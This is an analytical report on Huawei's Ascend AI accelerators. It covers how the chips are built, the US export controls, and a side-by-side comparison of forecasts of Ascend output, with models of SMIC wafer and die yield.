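# Huawei Ascend AI Accelerators: Predicted and Actual Output and Performance

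## What an Ascend chip is and what goes into one

Ascend is the line of chips that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, designs for training and running AI models. It is China's leading alternative to the processors of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. Huawei sells the chips on cards, in servers and in systems that link several hundred of them, and rents out time on them through its cloud business. Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes.

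Between 2023 and 2026, US officials, banks, research firms and Nvidia gave widely different estimates of Ascend output. One reported figure for 2025 was 200,000 chips. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) thought that figure far too low and expected 805,000.

Estimates of Huawei's output mattered because Washington was debating whether to let Nvidia sell AI chips to China. Supporters of sales cited high estimates, arguing that if Huawei could supply China anyway, a ban would mostly send Nvidia's customers to Huawei. Opponents cited low estimates, arguing that Nvidia's chips would give China computing power it could not produce itself.

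### From wafer to server

The research institute Epoch AI points out that people use "chip" for both a single piece of silicon and the finished device, which may hold a dozen pieces. The finished device is also called a package or a unit, and most forecasts of "Ascend chips" count packages. The difference matters for the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025.

A 910C begins as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon normally 300 millimetres across. A contract chipmaker, or foundry, prints many copies of the same circuit on it, each called a die. Dies that do the computing are called logic dies. Huawei has obtained them from SMIC, China's largest foundry, and from TSMC of Taiwan, which US rules have barred from supplying Huawei since September 2020.

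Epoch AI puts each of the 910C's logic dies at about 665 square millimetres, which is large given that the practical maximum for a single die is around 850. A 300 mm wafer has an area of roughly 70,700 square millimetres, enough for at most 106 of these dies. The actual number is lower because rectangular dies cannot completely fill a round wafer.

Not all of those work. The foundry tests the dies, saws the wafer apart and sets aside the failures. The share that works is the die yield. Defects fall more or less evenly over the wafer, so a large die is more likely to catch one than a small die, and yield drops exponentially as the area grows. Suppose that half of all 665 mm² dies work. On the same production line, with the same density of defects, the yield of a 400 mm² die would be 0.5 raised to the power 400/665, or about 66%. (The 50% is only for illustration.)

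A company can store good dies for months or years before packaging them. Analysts call such a stock a die bank. Huawei built one from TSMC dies, so its output in a given year could be well above what SMIC made that year.

The other costly ingredient is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of several stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. A logic die can only compute as fast as data reaches it, and memory on a separate circuit board is too slow for large AI models, so HBM sits right beside the logic die. Thousands of very fine wires connect the two, usually through an interposer, a slab of silicon that lies under both.

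*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384 (2025)*, a technical paper on Huawei's largest system of that year, describes a package that combines two identical logic dies with eight memory stacks, which the dies share. Each stack holds 16 gigabytes, for a total of 128. Each die has 24 cores for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of an AI model's work, and 48 for simpler operations on lists of numbers. The paper calls the chip just "Ascend 910", but the two-die design belongs to the 910C.

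Some packages also fail, and the share that works is the packaging yield. A failure at this stage is expensive because one bad 910C can waste two good logic dies and eight good memory stacks.

Eight working 910C packages go into each server, along with four of Huawei's Kunpeng general-purpose CPUs and seven switch chips that carry data between them. Forty-eight of these servers make up a CloudMatrix 384, Huawei's system of 384 linked Ascend chips. The system fills 16 racks, 12 for the servers, with 32 Ascend chips per rack, and 4 for additional switches. One system therefore needs 768 good logic dies and 3,072 HBM stacks.

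Epoch AI assumes five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished Ascend chip, so a sizable part of one year's output depends on wafers started the year before.

Making an Ascend chip also requires foreign suppliers. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) called it a misconception that the 910C is made in China. Huawei designs the chip there, but they traced most of the logic dies to TSMC and the memory to South Korea. SMIC's own production lines rely on American, Dutch and Japanese equipment.

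### The scarcest input sets the output

Since each 910C needs two logic dies and eight stacks, a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. For any Ascend model that uses HBM, the number of working packages is:

packages = the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per package) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per package) × packaging yield

The yield applies after the comparison, to whichever of the two figures is smaller.

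For example, in April 2025 Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC had supplied 2.9 million logic dies and that the HBM stockpile was 13 million stacks. If Huawei had used everything for 910Cs, the dies would have been enough for 1.45 million packages and the memory for 1.625 million, so the supply of dies would have limited output to 1.45 million. With a packaging yield of 90%, again chosen for illustration, about 1.3 million would have worked.

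If SMIC then supplies more dies, the first 350,000 good ones increase the number of 910Cs that can be built, because they bring the total to 3.25 million, exactly enough to match the available HBM. The next million would stay in the die bank until more HBM arrived. A forecaster who counted only dies would therefore overestimate 910C output by half a million.

Published estimates do not always account for packaging losses. The same SemiAnalysis article says that 13 million stacks can supply 1.6 million 910Cs. That figure is 13 million divided by eight, with no allowance for packaging losses, so it is best read as a ceiling.

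The input that limits production can also change from year to year. By September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have enough capacity by the end of the year, and memory to become the limit as the foreign stockpile ran down. Memory was still short more than a year later. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Chinese makers could not produce enough HBM and that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* reports that Huawei acknowledged at its 2026 conference that its production capacity did not meet domestic demand, but the article does not say which input was short.

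### The Ascend line

Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019. The amount of silicon and memory counted as "one chip" has changed considerably since then, although the later names suggest only small revisions.

The 910B, the main model of 2024, has a single logic die. xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910*, a technical profile of the family, describes the 910C as essentially two 910Bs in one package, with twice the HBM. That implies 64 gigabytes for the 910B, or four stacks if they are the same size as the 910C's. Both models would then use four stacks per logic die, and a given stock of parts could make twice as many 910Bs as 910Cs. A count of Ascend chips is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many are of each model. SemiAnalysis divided the 2.9 million TSMC dies between 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, for a total of 1.85 million chips. If all the dies went into 910Cs, they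 would make 1.45 million.

Huawei changed the design for its 2026 chips, which Xu (2025) announced in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech at Huawei's annual conference. The two chips use the same logic silicon but different memory. The Ascend 950PR is for recommendation systems and for prefill, the stage at which a language model reads the prompt. The Ascend 950DT is for training and for decode, the stage at which the model writes its answer piece by piece. Decode needs the faster memory because it reads the model's weights repeatedly.

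Epoch AI estimates that each 950 has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each, down from two of 665 mm² in the 910C. That is 40% less silicon per package. Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yield, because it expected to depend much more on SMIC for the 950 than it had for the 910C.

| Chip | Year | Logic dies per package | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | 2019 | 1 | HBM, probably less than in the 910B |
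| Ascend 910B | Main chip of 2024 | 1 | 64 GB of HBM (half the 910C's) |
| Ascend 910C | Main chip of 2025 | 2 | 128 GB of HBM |
| Ascend 950PR | First quarter of 2026 | 2 | 128 GB of Huawei's HiBL 1.0, probably not true HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 (planned) | 2 | 144 GB of Huawei's HiZQ 2.0 HBM; also a 96 GB version |

Xu presented the 950PR's memory, HiBL 1.0, as a low-cost HBM of Huawei's own, but Epoch AI doubts that it is HBM at all. The 950PR has the same memory capacity as the 910C but half the bandwidth, and in a picture said to show the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies for HBM. The memory is more likely close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, already produced in quantity. The evidence is thin (one unconfirmed picture and a specification sheet), but the timing fits, since the 950PR went into production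 at the start of 2026, when CXMT was making very little HBM.

If Epoch AI is right that a shortage of HBM does not limit the 950PR, forecasters can no longer estimate total Ascend output with a single calculation. They have to estimate each model's output from its own memory supply, add the results, and check that the two 950 models together do not use more logic dies than SMIC can make. Epoch AI built its 2026 estimate from separate memory supplies.

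### The US rules that shaped supply

Most of the rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The rules restricted Huawei's inputs one at a time.

- 16 May 2019: the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) named Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States, among them HiSilicon, which designs its chips. Suppliers now needed a licence to send them anything subject to US export rules, and the bureau would presume against granting one. TSMC could still make Huawei's chips.

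- September 2020: the end of TSMC supply. That May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) had extended its control to certain goods made abroad, where the seller knew that they were going to Huawei. The legal basis is the use of American technology, software or tools in making the goods, and TSMC's factories use all of these. Huawei later got TSMC dies anyway, through another company.

- 7 October 2022: chips and tools. The bureau restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them, which affected Nvidia as a seller and SMIC as a buyer. It revised the limits for chips and added more equipment in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) recounts both rounds.

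- 2 December 2024: HBM. The same 2024 rule put controls on high-bandwidth memory for the first time. They cover certain foreign-made HBM as well as American, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) explains, and so reach the South Korean makers. Exporters had until 31 December to comply, and by Patel and colleagues' count Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the meantime. The rule also left a gap for memory that is already in a package, because officials judge the package by its processor. Stan describes smugglers who attach HBM to processors too weak to need a licence, carry the packages into mainland China and melt the solder to get the memory back.

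## Collecting the output predictions and putting them in the same unit

Forecasts of Huawei's Ascend output in 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 1 million chips, and forecasts for 2026 ranged from 250,000 to "a few million". Much of the spread reflects disagreement about SMIC's factories and the supply of memory, but some arises only because forecasters counted different things. Officials gave figures for capacity, analysts for shipments, Nvidia for sales, and Bloomberg's sources partly for dies. Several totals also combine the single-die 910B with the two-die 910C without giving the number of each.

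### Early judgements, 2023 to early 2025

China's ability to make advanced chips became hotly debated in 2023, when Huawei launched a phone with a 7-nanometre-class processor, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025). SMIC uses the same class of process for Ascend dies.

In June 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a study of the 910B. CSET compared Huawei's technical documents for the original 910 and the 910B, and checked them against documents for more than 20 servers that use the chips. It found that the 910B has 20 to 25 active AI cores, down from 30 to 32 in the original. CSET suggested that SMIC's yield might be so poor that Huawei had to switch off faulty cores, or that Huawei might have designed a smaller die to get more dies from SMIC's limited supply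 of 7 nm wafers.

CSET expected low yields and scarce capacity to keep limiting China's access to advanced AI chips, at least in the short term, but it did not estimate a number of chips. It also noted that Huawei had to choose between making phone processors and AI chips on the same production lines. Export Compliance Daily's trade-press summary, *Despite Chip Progress, Huawei Facing Export Control, Production Hurdles, Report Says* (2024), highlighted the same production limits.

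The amount of silicon in one 910C was still unclear in 2024. Huawei's documents for the top 910C model first listed 50 AI cores and later only 24, the same as a 910B. CSET concluded that Huawei had cut the design back, possibly because of manufacturing problems. The 910C of 2025 has two dies with 24 matrix cores each, so an estimate based on the revised documents would have allowed for half the silicon it needs.

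The first large numbers appeared in early 2025 in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Its author, Gregory Allen, supports export controls. Government officials had told CSIS that TSMC made more than 2 million 910B logic dies for Huawei through shell companies, which Allen noted was enough for 1 million 910Cs. Allen also cited industry sources as saying that only about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, which would reduce the total to 750,000.

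Allen also estimated how much SMIC might produce. CSIS's sources said SMIC was aiming for 50,000 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2025. At about 80 dies per wafer, that is 4 million dies a month. At the 20% yield CSIS assumed, 800,000 would work, enough for 400,000 910Cs. Over a year, that comes to 4.8 million 910Cs before packaging losses, or 3.6 million after.

Allen presented this as a hypothetical in which every 7 nm wafer goes to Ascend. In practice, Huawei also needs wafers for phones, laptops and telecoms equipment, and SMIC has other customers. Allen also said he did not know how much memory Huawei had, but he still concluded that China would have millions of Ascend chips within a year or two.

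### The forecasts for 2025

Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at the Japanese bank Mizuho, predicted that Huawei would ship 700,000 Ascend chips in 2025. He thought that poor yield was limiting shipments. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, took the 700,000 figure from the website Wccftech around the time the US banned Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025.

His total covers the 910A, 910B and 910C. The 910A is presumably the original 910, since CSET lists several models of that chip with an "A" in their names. TSMC had to stop making it in 2020, so any shipped in 2025 would have come from old stock. TechNode does not report how the 700,000 divides among the models. The chips would need from about 700,000 logic dies, if nearly all were single-die models, to about 1.4 million, if nearly all were two-die 910Cs.

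The Wall Street Journal had a higher figure. According to TrendForce, the newspaper reported that Huawei was set to deliver more than 800,000 Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs in 2025 to customers including state telecoms companies and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. This sounds like a delivery plan and, like Mizuho's number, isn't broken down by model.

#### The 200,000 figure

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a much lower number when he testified to Congress in early June 2025. He said China could probably produce about 200,000 advanced chips, of the kind that train AI or run smartphones, according to Bloomberg's account, which Zuhair quotes in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Says China Is Far Behind*.

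The figure is hard to believe if Lutnick was including phone processors. They are much smaller than AI chips, and Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC gave Ascend only a small part of its capacity because phone processors made better business sense. Lutnick more likely meant only AI chips, but he could have meant Huawei's or every company's.

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, asked Jeffrey Kessler about this at a hearing on 12 June. Kessler is the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security. According to Zafar's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, Huizenga asked whether 200,000 was the government's formal estimate and whether it covered Huawei alone or all Chinese AI chips. The official record of the hearing is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget* (2025).

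Kessler's answer was narrower than Lutnick's statement. Reuters' *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* (2025) quotes him as saying that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". He projected that most or all of those chips would go to companies in China.

Kessler gave an upper limit on Huawei's capacity to make AI chips, but accounts of the hearing soon reported it less precisely. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) states that Huawei "will be able to make just 200,000" Ascend chips, which turns the limit into an estimate. Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter that summarises hearings, drops both the limit and the restriction to Huawei, reporting that Kessler affirmed that China's chip production was expected to reach 200,000.

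Neither Reuters nor Zafar reports how the department arrived at the figure. It is also unclear what "production capacity" covers, because Huawei was still packaging dies that TSMC had made earlier. If the department counted only what SMIC could make in 2025, Huawei could have shipped well over 200,000 chips without contradicting Kessler. If it counted every chip that Huawei could finish that year, including those with TSMC dies, his statement conflicts with the predictions from the banks and research firms.

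Kessler had a reason to prefer a low number, because low Chinese output suggests that his bureau's export controls work. But he was also there to ask for $303 million, the largest budget in the bureau's history, which would have been harder to justify if Huawei posed no threat. He told the committee not to take comfort in the figure, because China was catching up quickly. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, called 200,000 a surprisingly small number.

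#### Nvidia's report

Nvidia gave its own figures in a 2025 report to the US government. It put Huawei's AI chip sales at 200,000 to 450,000 for 2024 and predicted 1 million for 2025. Nvidia wanted permission to sell in China, and warned that Huawei's production and sales would rise sharply if Nvidia stayed shut out. The Wire China, a news magazine, obtained the report and described it in 2026.

Nvidia based its estimate of one million on numbers it collected from CSIS, SemiAnalysis and Wall Street firms including Bernstein and Morgan Stanley, and did no new modelling. The estimate therefore should not count as independent of those from CSIS and SemiAnalysis, even though Nvidia knows the market best.

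The report also forecast that by the end of 2026 SMIC would have made more than 700,000 910Cs and would be making 50,000 a month, and that by 2027 it would be producing several million of the less advanced 910Bs. Making 50,000 a month amounts to 600,000 a year, well below the million that Nvidia expected Huawei to sell in 2025. The two forecasts are consistent if many of the million were 910Bs or contained dies from TSMC, since the later figures cover only SMIC's production and mostly the 910C.

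#### SemiAnalysis's model

SemiAnalysis published the most detailed forecast, on 8 September 2025. Patel and colleagues put shipments at 507,000 units in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. They modelled SMIC's wafers, yields and packaging, added the dies from TSMC and compared the result with the memory available. Because they give the number of 910Cs, their total converts to dies with little guesswork. If the other 152,000 units are 910Bs:

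653,000 × 2 + 152,000 × 1 = 1,458,000 logic dies

They wrote that the total for 2025 would have been 1.175 million units with unlimited memory. Elsewhere in the article, they expect a higher total from SMIC alone that year: 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. The two totals cannot both be counts of finished packages on the same assumptions. One of them may be a count of dies, but they do not say.

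SemiAnalysis sells its research, and the article argues for stricter controls on memory and on Chinese memory makers. That position fits its forecast that memory limits Huawei's output, but it does not explain why its 2025 figure is four times the government's. A figure that high counts against the view that the controls had already stopped Huawei.

#### What Huawei told its customers

In September 2025, people with knowledge of Huawei's plans told Bloomberg that the company had offered customers 200,000 910Cs earlier that year, for sale by the end of 2025. They said it had set aside about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly for some projects with government connections. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reposted an account of the story.

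That makes 300,000 910Cs, of which 200,000 would go to outside customers. A forecaster who counted only sales would miss the other 100,000. Lutnick and Kessler also gave a figure of 200,000, but none of the accounts connects it to this one.

### The forecasts for 2026

SemiAnalysis expected output to fall once the foreign memory ran out. Patel and colleagues thought CXMT would make only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. At eight stacks per 910C, that is enough for 250,000 chips, and they gave a range of 250,000 to 300,000. The forecast assumes that nobody smuggles in more memory. It depends almost entirely on the memory supply, since the same model gave more than 5 million 910Cs when memory was not a limit.

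Three weeks later, Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that Huawei would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, and raise the output of the whole Ascend line to as many as 1.6 million dies. Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year*, which dates the story to 30 September, gives the comparable figure for 2025 as at most 1 million dies. The 2026 figures are Huawei's targets as described by insiders. Huawei could miss them, and the insiders may have had their own reasons for talking, but they were closer to production than any outside analyst.

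On 9 December 2025 Bloomberg reported a far higher estimate from the White House. The Trump administration had just decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, and Huawei's progress was one of the reasons given. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* quotes Bloomberg's report that officials had concluded Huawei "would be capable in 2026 of producing a few million" 910Cs. The CloudMatrix 384's performance had also impressed them.

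The number comes from a single unnamed source, with no method given. It describes what Huawei could make, which may be well above what it planned to make. It also supported a decision the administration had already made. Three million 910Cs would need 6 million logic dies, almost four times the number in Huawei's reported plan. The published figures closest to "a few million" are CSIS's hypothetical and SemiAnalysis's unlimited-memory case, both of which leave out memory limits. Nothing in the reports shows that officials used either.

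John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), objected three days later in a letter to Lutnick, who had put China's output at 200,000 six months earlier. He wrote that the 910C depended on parts from Taiwan and South Korea, and that it was far from clear that China could make the chip at scale by itself, "or even at all". He asked to see the analysis behind the decision and set a deadline of 15 January 2026. Moolenaar opposed the sale, so he had an interest in a low estimate of China's output.

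Also in December, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations tested in *China's AI Chip Deficit* how far Huawei would lag even on generous assumptions. He assumed output of 800,000 910Cs in 2025, then 2 million Huawei AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, according to The Wire China. These numbers are scenarios chosen to favour Huawei, not his forecasts. McGuire had helped to design the US controls and wanted to keep them.

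### The forecasts side by side

The last column of the table converts each figure into logic dies. Where a forecaster did not break a figure down by chip model, the column gives a range, calculated with one die per chip at the low end and two at the high end. The conversion does not account for packages that fail.

| Date | Forecaster | Year | Quantity counted | Models | Figure | Logic dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
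| Early 2025 | CSIS | No year (stock) | Dies from TSMC | 910C | Enough for 1 million | Over 2 million |
| About April 2025 | Mizuho | 2025 | Shipments | 910A, 910B, 910C | 700,000 | 0.7–1.4 million |
| By 5 June 2025 | Wall Street Journal | 2025 | Deliveries | 910B, 910C | Over 800,000 | At least 0.8 million |
| Early June 2025 | Lutnick | 2025 | Possible production | "Advanced chips" | About 200,000 | Unclear |
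| 12 June 2025 | Kessler | 2025 | Capacity | All Ascend | At most 200,000 | At most 0.4 million |
| 2025 | Nvidia | 2025 | Sales | Huawei AI chips | 1 million | 1–2 million |
| 8 September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 2025 | Shipments | 653,000 910Cs; the rest probably 910Bs | 805,000 | 1.46 million |
| By 30 September 2025 | Huawei, to customers | 2025 | Sales and own use | 910C | 300,000 | 0.6 million |
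| 30 September 2025 | Bloomberg's sources | 2025 | Dies | All Ascend | At most 1 million dies | At most 1 million |
| December 2025 | McGuire (scenario) | 2025 | Production | 910C | 800,000 | 1.6 million |
| 2025 | Nvidia | To end of 2026 | SMIC production | 910C | Over 700,000 | Over 1.4 million |
| 8 September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 2026 | Production with Chinese HBM only | 910C | 250,000–300,000 | 0.5–0.6 million |
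| 30 September 2025 | Bloomberg's sources | 2026 | Planned production | 910C and a newer chip | 600,000 and 100,000 | Up to 1.6 million |
| 9 December 2025 | White House officials | 2026 | Possible production | 910C | "A few million" | 4 million or more |
| December 2025 | McGuire (scenario) | 2026 | Production | Huawei AI chips | 2 million | 2–4 million |
| 2025 | Nvidia | 2027 | SMIC production | 910B | Several million | Several million |
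| December 2025 | McGuire (scenario) | 2027 | Production | Huawei AI chips | 4 million | 4–8 million |

Some forecasts cannot go into a table of chip counts because they measure computing power. Testifying to the Senate Banking Committee in June, Feith (2026) cited an estimate by the think tank IFP that Huawei would make between 62,000 and 160,000 "B300-equivalents" in 2026. Each unit is the computing power of one Nvidia B300, so a reader who mistook the figure for a count of Ascend chips would greatly underestimate Huawei's output.

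### Turning packages into dies and back

To convert a forecast from packages to dies, multiply the number of each model by its dies per package and add the results. Bloomberg's figures for 2026 allow a check, because the sources gave both units. Besides the 600,000 910Cs, according to the account on MEXC, Huawei planned 100,000 of a newer chip with four dies in each package:

600,000 × 2 + 100,000 × 4 = 1,200,000 + 400,000 = 1,600,000 dies

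The total matches the reported 1.6 million exactly, which is a little suspicious because it leaves no dies for packages that fail. Bloomberg's sources said their estimates included dies already in stock and Huawei's own calculations of failure rates, so the 1.6 million are probably dies that Huawei expected to end up in working chips. If they were instead all the dies going into packaging, CSIS's 75% survival rate would leave about 525,000 working chips out of 700,000.

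The four-die design is also doubtful. Industry observers first called the newer chip the 910D, and the account on MEXC identifies it as the 950DT, which Epoch AI estimates has only two logic dies. With two dies each, the 100,000 newer chips would need 200,000 dies, bringing the total to 1.4 million dies.

The missing 200,000 might be another kind of die. The original Ascend 910 had a separate input/output die, which CSET left out of its analysis because it was made with an older, easier process. If the newer chip has two of these as well as its two logic dies, Bloomberg's sources could have counted four. They could also have been describing a design that Huawei later dropped. Either way, the reported total is 1.6 million, and it is based on a four-die chip that remains unconfirmed.

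Mistaking 1.6 million dies for 1.6 million chips gives a count 2.3 times the 700,000 packages in Huawei's plan. If Huawei made only 910Cs, the count would be too high by a factor of exactly two.

Some figures in the policy debate appear to count dies as "chips". Nvidia's report cited Reuters for a stockpile of 2 to 3 million Huawei "AI chips" made by TSMC, and Moolenaar's letter mentions nearly 3 million "chips". These are almost certainly the dies that CSIS put at more than 2 million and SemiAnalysis at 2.9 million. That many dies would make 2 to 3 million 910Bs, which use one die each, but only 1 to 1.5 million 910Cs, which use two.

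Lennart Heim, a researcher on chips and AI policy, told The Wire China that the stockpile was tiny compared with US production in 2025 and 2026, which would be equivalent to more than 60 million 910Cs. A stockpile of 2 to 3 million 910Cs would be 3% to 5% of that. But the 2 to 3 million figure counts dies, so the share is about half as large, which strengthens Heim's point.

The choice of unit can change whether output seems to grow. Bloomberg's headline said that Huawei would double its output, which was true of the 910C, planned to rise from about 300,000 in 2025 to 600,000 in 2026. Measured in dies, the planned increase was 60%, from 1 million to 1.6 million. The 910Cs made in 2025 used two dies each, or 600,000 in total. If the other 400,000 dies all went into single-die 910Bs, Huawei would have made 700,000 packages in 2025, the same number as it planned for 2026.

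## Estimating how many good dies SMIC could make

Most of the new dies that Huawei planned to use in 2026 had to come from SMIC. Forecasters estimate SMIC's contribution by multiplying four numbers:

good dies per month = wafers per month × share given to Ascend × dies per wafer × die yield

Suppose SMIC processes 45,000 advanced wafers a month and uses 10% of them for Ascend dies. If 80 dies fit on a wafer and 30% work, SMIC makes 45,000 × 0.10 × 80 × 0.30 = 108,000 good dies a month, or about 1.3 million a year. At two dies each, that is enough for about 650,000 910Cs before packaging losses. If Ascend's share of the wafers is 5% instead, these estimates halve.

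### Dies on a wafer

A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is:

dies per wafer = π(d/2)² ÷ S − πd ÷ √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die.

For the 910C's 665 mm² die on a 300 mm wafer, the formula gives 106 − 26 = 80, the same number that CSIS used. For the Ascend 950's 400 mm² die, it gives 176.7 − 33.3, or about 143. The real count can differ by a few because of the die's shape, the gaps left for the saw and an unusable ring at the wafer's edge.

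An error in die size matters more. In 2024, Tom's Hardware guessed in *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* that the 910B's main die was only slightly larger than the original 910's 456 mm². About 120 dies of that size would fit on a wafer, about 50% more than with Epoch AI's later figure of 665 mm².

### From defects to yield

If defects fall at random and any one of them ruins a die, the yield is:

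yield = exp(−defect density × die area)

Defect density is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. People outside SMIC cannot measure it directly, but they can calculate it from the known yield of one chip and then use it to estimate the yield of a chip of another size.

Epoch AI does this with the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor, and assumes that 70% of the dies work. It calculates that an 800 mm² die made with the same defect density would yield only 12%. The same method works for the two Ascend dies:

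defect density = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 cm² = 0.26 per cm²

910C die: exp(−0.26 × 6.65) = 18%

Ascend 950 die: exp(−0.26 × 4.00) = 35%

A wafer then holds about 14 good 910C dies (18% of 80) or 50 good 950 dies (35% of 143). Both chips use two dies, so one wafer is enough for about seven 910Cs or 25 Ascend 950s. To build 100,000 of either chip, Huawei would need about 14,000 wafers for the 910C or 4,000 for the 950, not counting packaging losses.

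A wafer of the smaller dies provides more than twice as much working silicon in total, which is a good reason to shrink the die. *The $100 Billion Question*, an analysis by the chip teardown firm TechInsights, describes joining smaller dies with advanced packaging as a way for Chinese companies to reach reasonable yields and large volumes. The drawback is that more of the work moves to packaging.

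The 35% figure needs some caution because SMIC makes the Kirin 9020 and the 950 on different processes. The Kirin 9020 uses N+2, according to the teardown of a later phone chip in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). The 910C also uses N+2, but the 950 uses N+3, a newer and denser process.

N+3 is probably harder to make well. Export controls keep SMIC from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which can print very fine patterns in fewer steps. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet machines and splits one layer's pattern into several exposures that must line up almost perfectly, a technique called multi-patterning. Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3 matches the density of TSMC's N6 process but is less mature and relies much more heavily on multi-patterning.

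Still, N+3's defect density would have to be more than double N+2's to cancel the advantage of the smaller die. The number of good 400 mm² dies per wafer would fall to 14 only if the density rose from 0.26 to about 0.58 per cm².

### What the exponential formula leaves out

Real defects often come in clusters. A scratch or a patch of contamination may put ten defects on two dies and spare the dies around them, so more dies survive than if the same ten defects had landed separately. Chip engineers often allow for this with a different formula:

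yield = (1 + defect density × area ÷ α)^(−α)

A smaller α means that defects cluster more. If α is set to 3 for illustration and the defect density is recalculated so that the phone chip still yields 70%, the 910C die's yield rises from 18% to 24% and the 950 die's from 35% to 39%. The smaller 950 die still gives more good dies per wafer, 56 against 19 for the 910C, but the ratio between them falls.

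Huawei may also be able to sell dies with defects. As Tom's Hardware explains, nearly all large processors have defects, and makers disable the faulty cores and sell the chip with the remaining ones. CSET suspected that Huawei did this with the 910B.

This could change the count a great deal. At 0.26 defects per cm², about 18% of 665 mm² dies have no defects and another 31% have exactly one. If half of those single defects fell in cores that Huawei could switch off, the share of usable dies would rise to 33%. (The half is a guess, since some defects fall in parts of the die that every core needs.)

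If the exposures for a layer are misaligned, dies can fail across a large part of the wafer rather than at random. Tom's Hardware reports that TechInsights flagged yield problems on N+3, and warns that yield in a chip's wiring layers can collapse once alignment errors exceed what the design tolerates. The exponential formula assumes a steady rate of defects, so it cannot predict such a collapse.

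### The reported yields

The published yields for Ascend chips range from 20% to 50%, with much of the disagreement coming from unclear definitions.

The first 20% figure came from Chosun.biz, a Korean business newspaper, in 2024. According to Tom's Hardware, machine translations of the Korean differed on whether four in five 910Bs were unusable or merely had defects. Tom's Hardware doubted that Huawei would make the chip at a true yield of 20%, and guessed that 20% were perfect and many of the others could be sold at lower performance.

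In November 2024, a Reuters story carried by Daily Sabah as *US curbs bite, but Huawei aims high with 2025 AI chip plan* (2024) put the 910C's yield at around 20%, citing a source briefed on the results. It put the 910B's yield at around 50%, still low enough to make Huawei cut its production targets and delay orders. ByteDance had ordered more than 100,000 910Bs that year and received fewer than 30,000 by July.

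Reuters defined yield as the share of chips that come off the production line fully functional, which could mean either dies leaving SMIC or finished packages. If it meant dies, the gap between the 20% and 50% yields is odd, because both chips use the same kind of die, made on the same process.

The two figures are consistent if the 20% is the yield of the whole package. With a die yield of 50% and the 75% packaging yield that CSIS heard from industry sources, the chance that two random dies and the packaging all work is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 19%. But a manufacturer would normally test the dies first and package only good ones, and no source says Huawei skipped this step. The 20% may instead reflect early trial runs, since the 910C was then about to enter mass production.

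The 40% figure appeared in the Financial Times in February 2025. *Huawei’s Ascend 910C Chip Reportedly Achieves Yield Rates Equal To NVIDIA’s H100* (Zuhair) relays it as a yield of up to 40% for the 910C. *Washington has become a driver of China’s chip self-sufficiency* (Yoon, 2025), a column in the same newspaper, confirms the figure, stating that Huawei and SMIC had improved the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips to about 40%, from 20% a year earlier.

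The reported doubling in yield from 20% to 40% may compare two different chips. The 910C was not yet in mass production a year earlier, so the 20% was probably for the 910B, as in the Korean report. If Reuters was right that the 910B had already reached 50%, a 40% yield for the 910C doesn't show that SMIC's process had improved.

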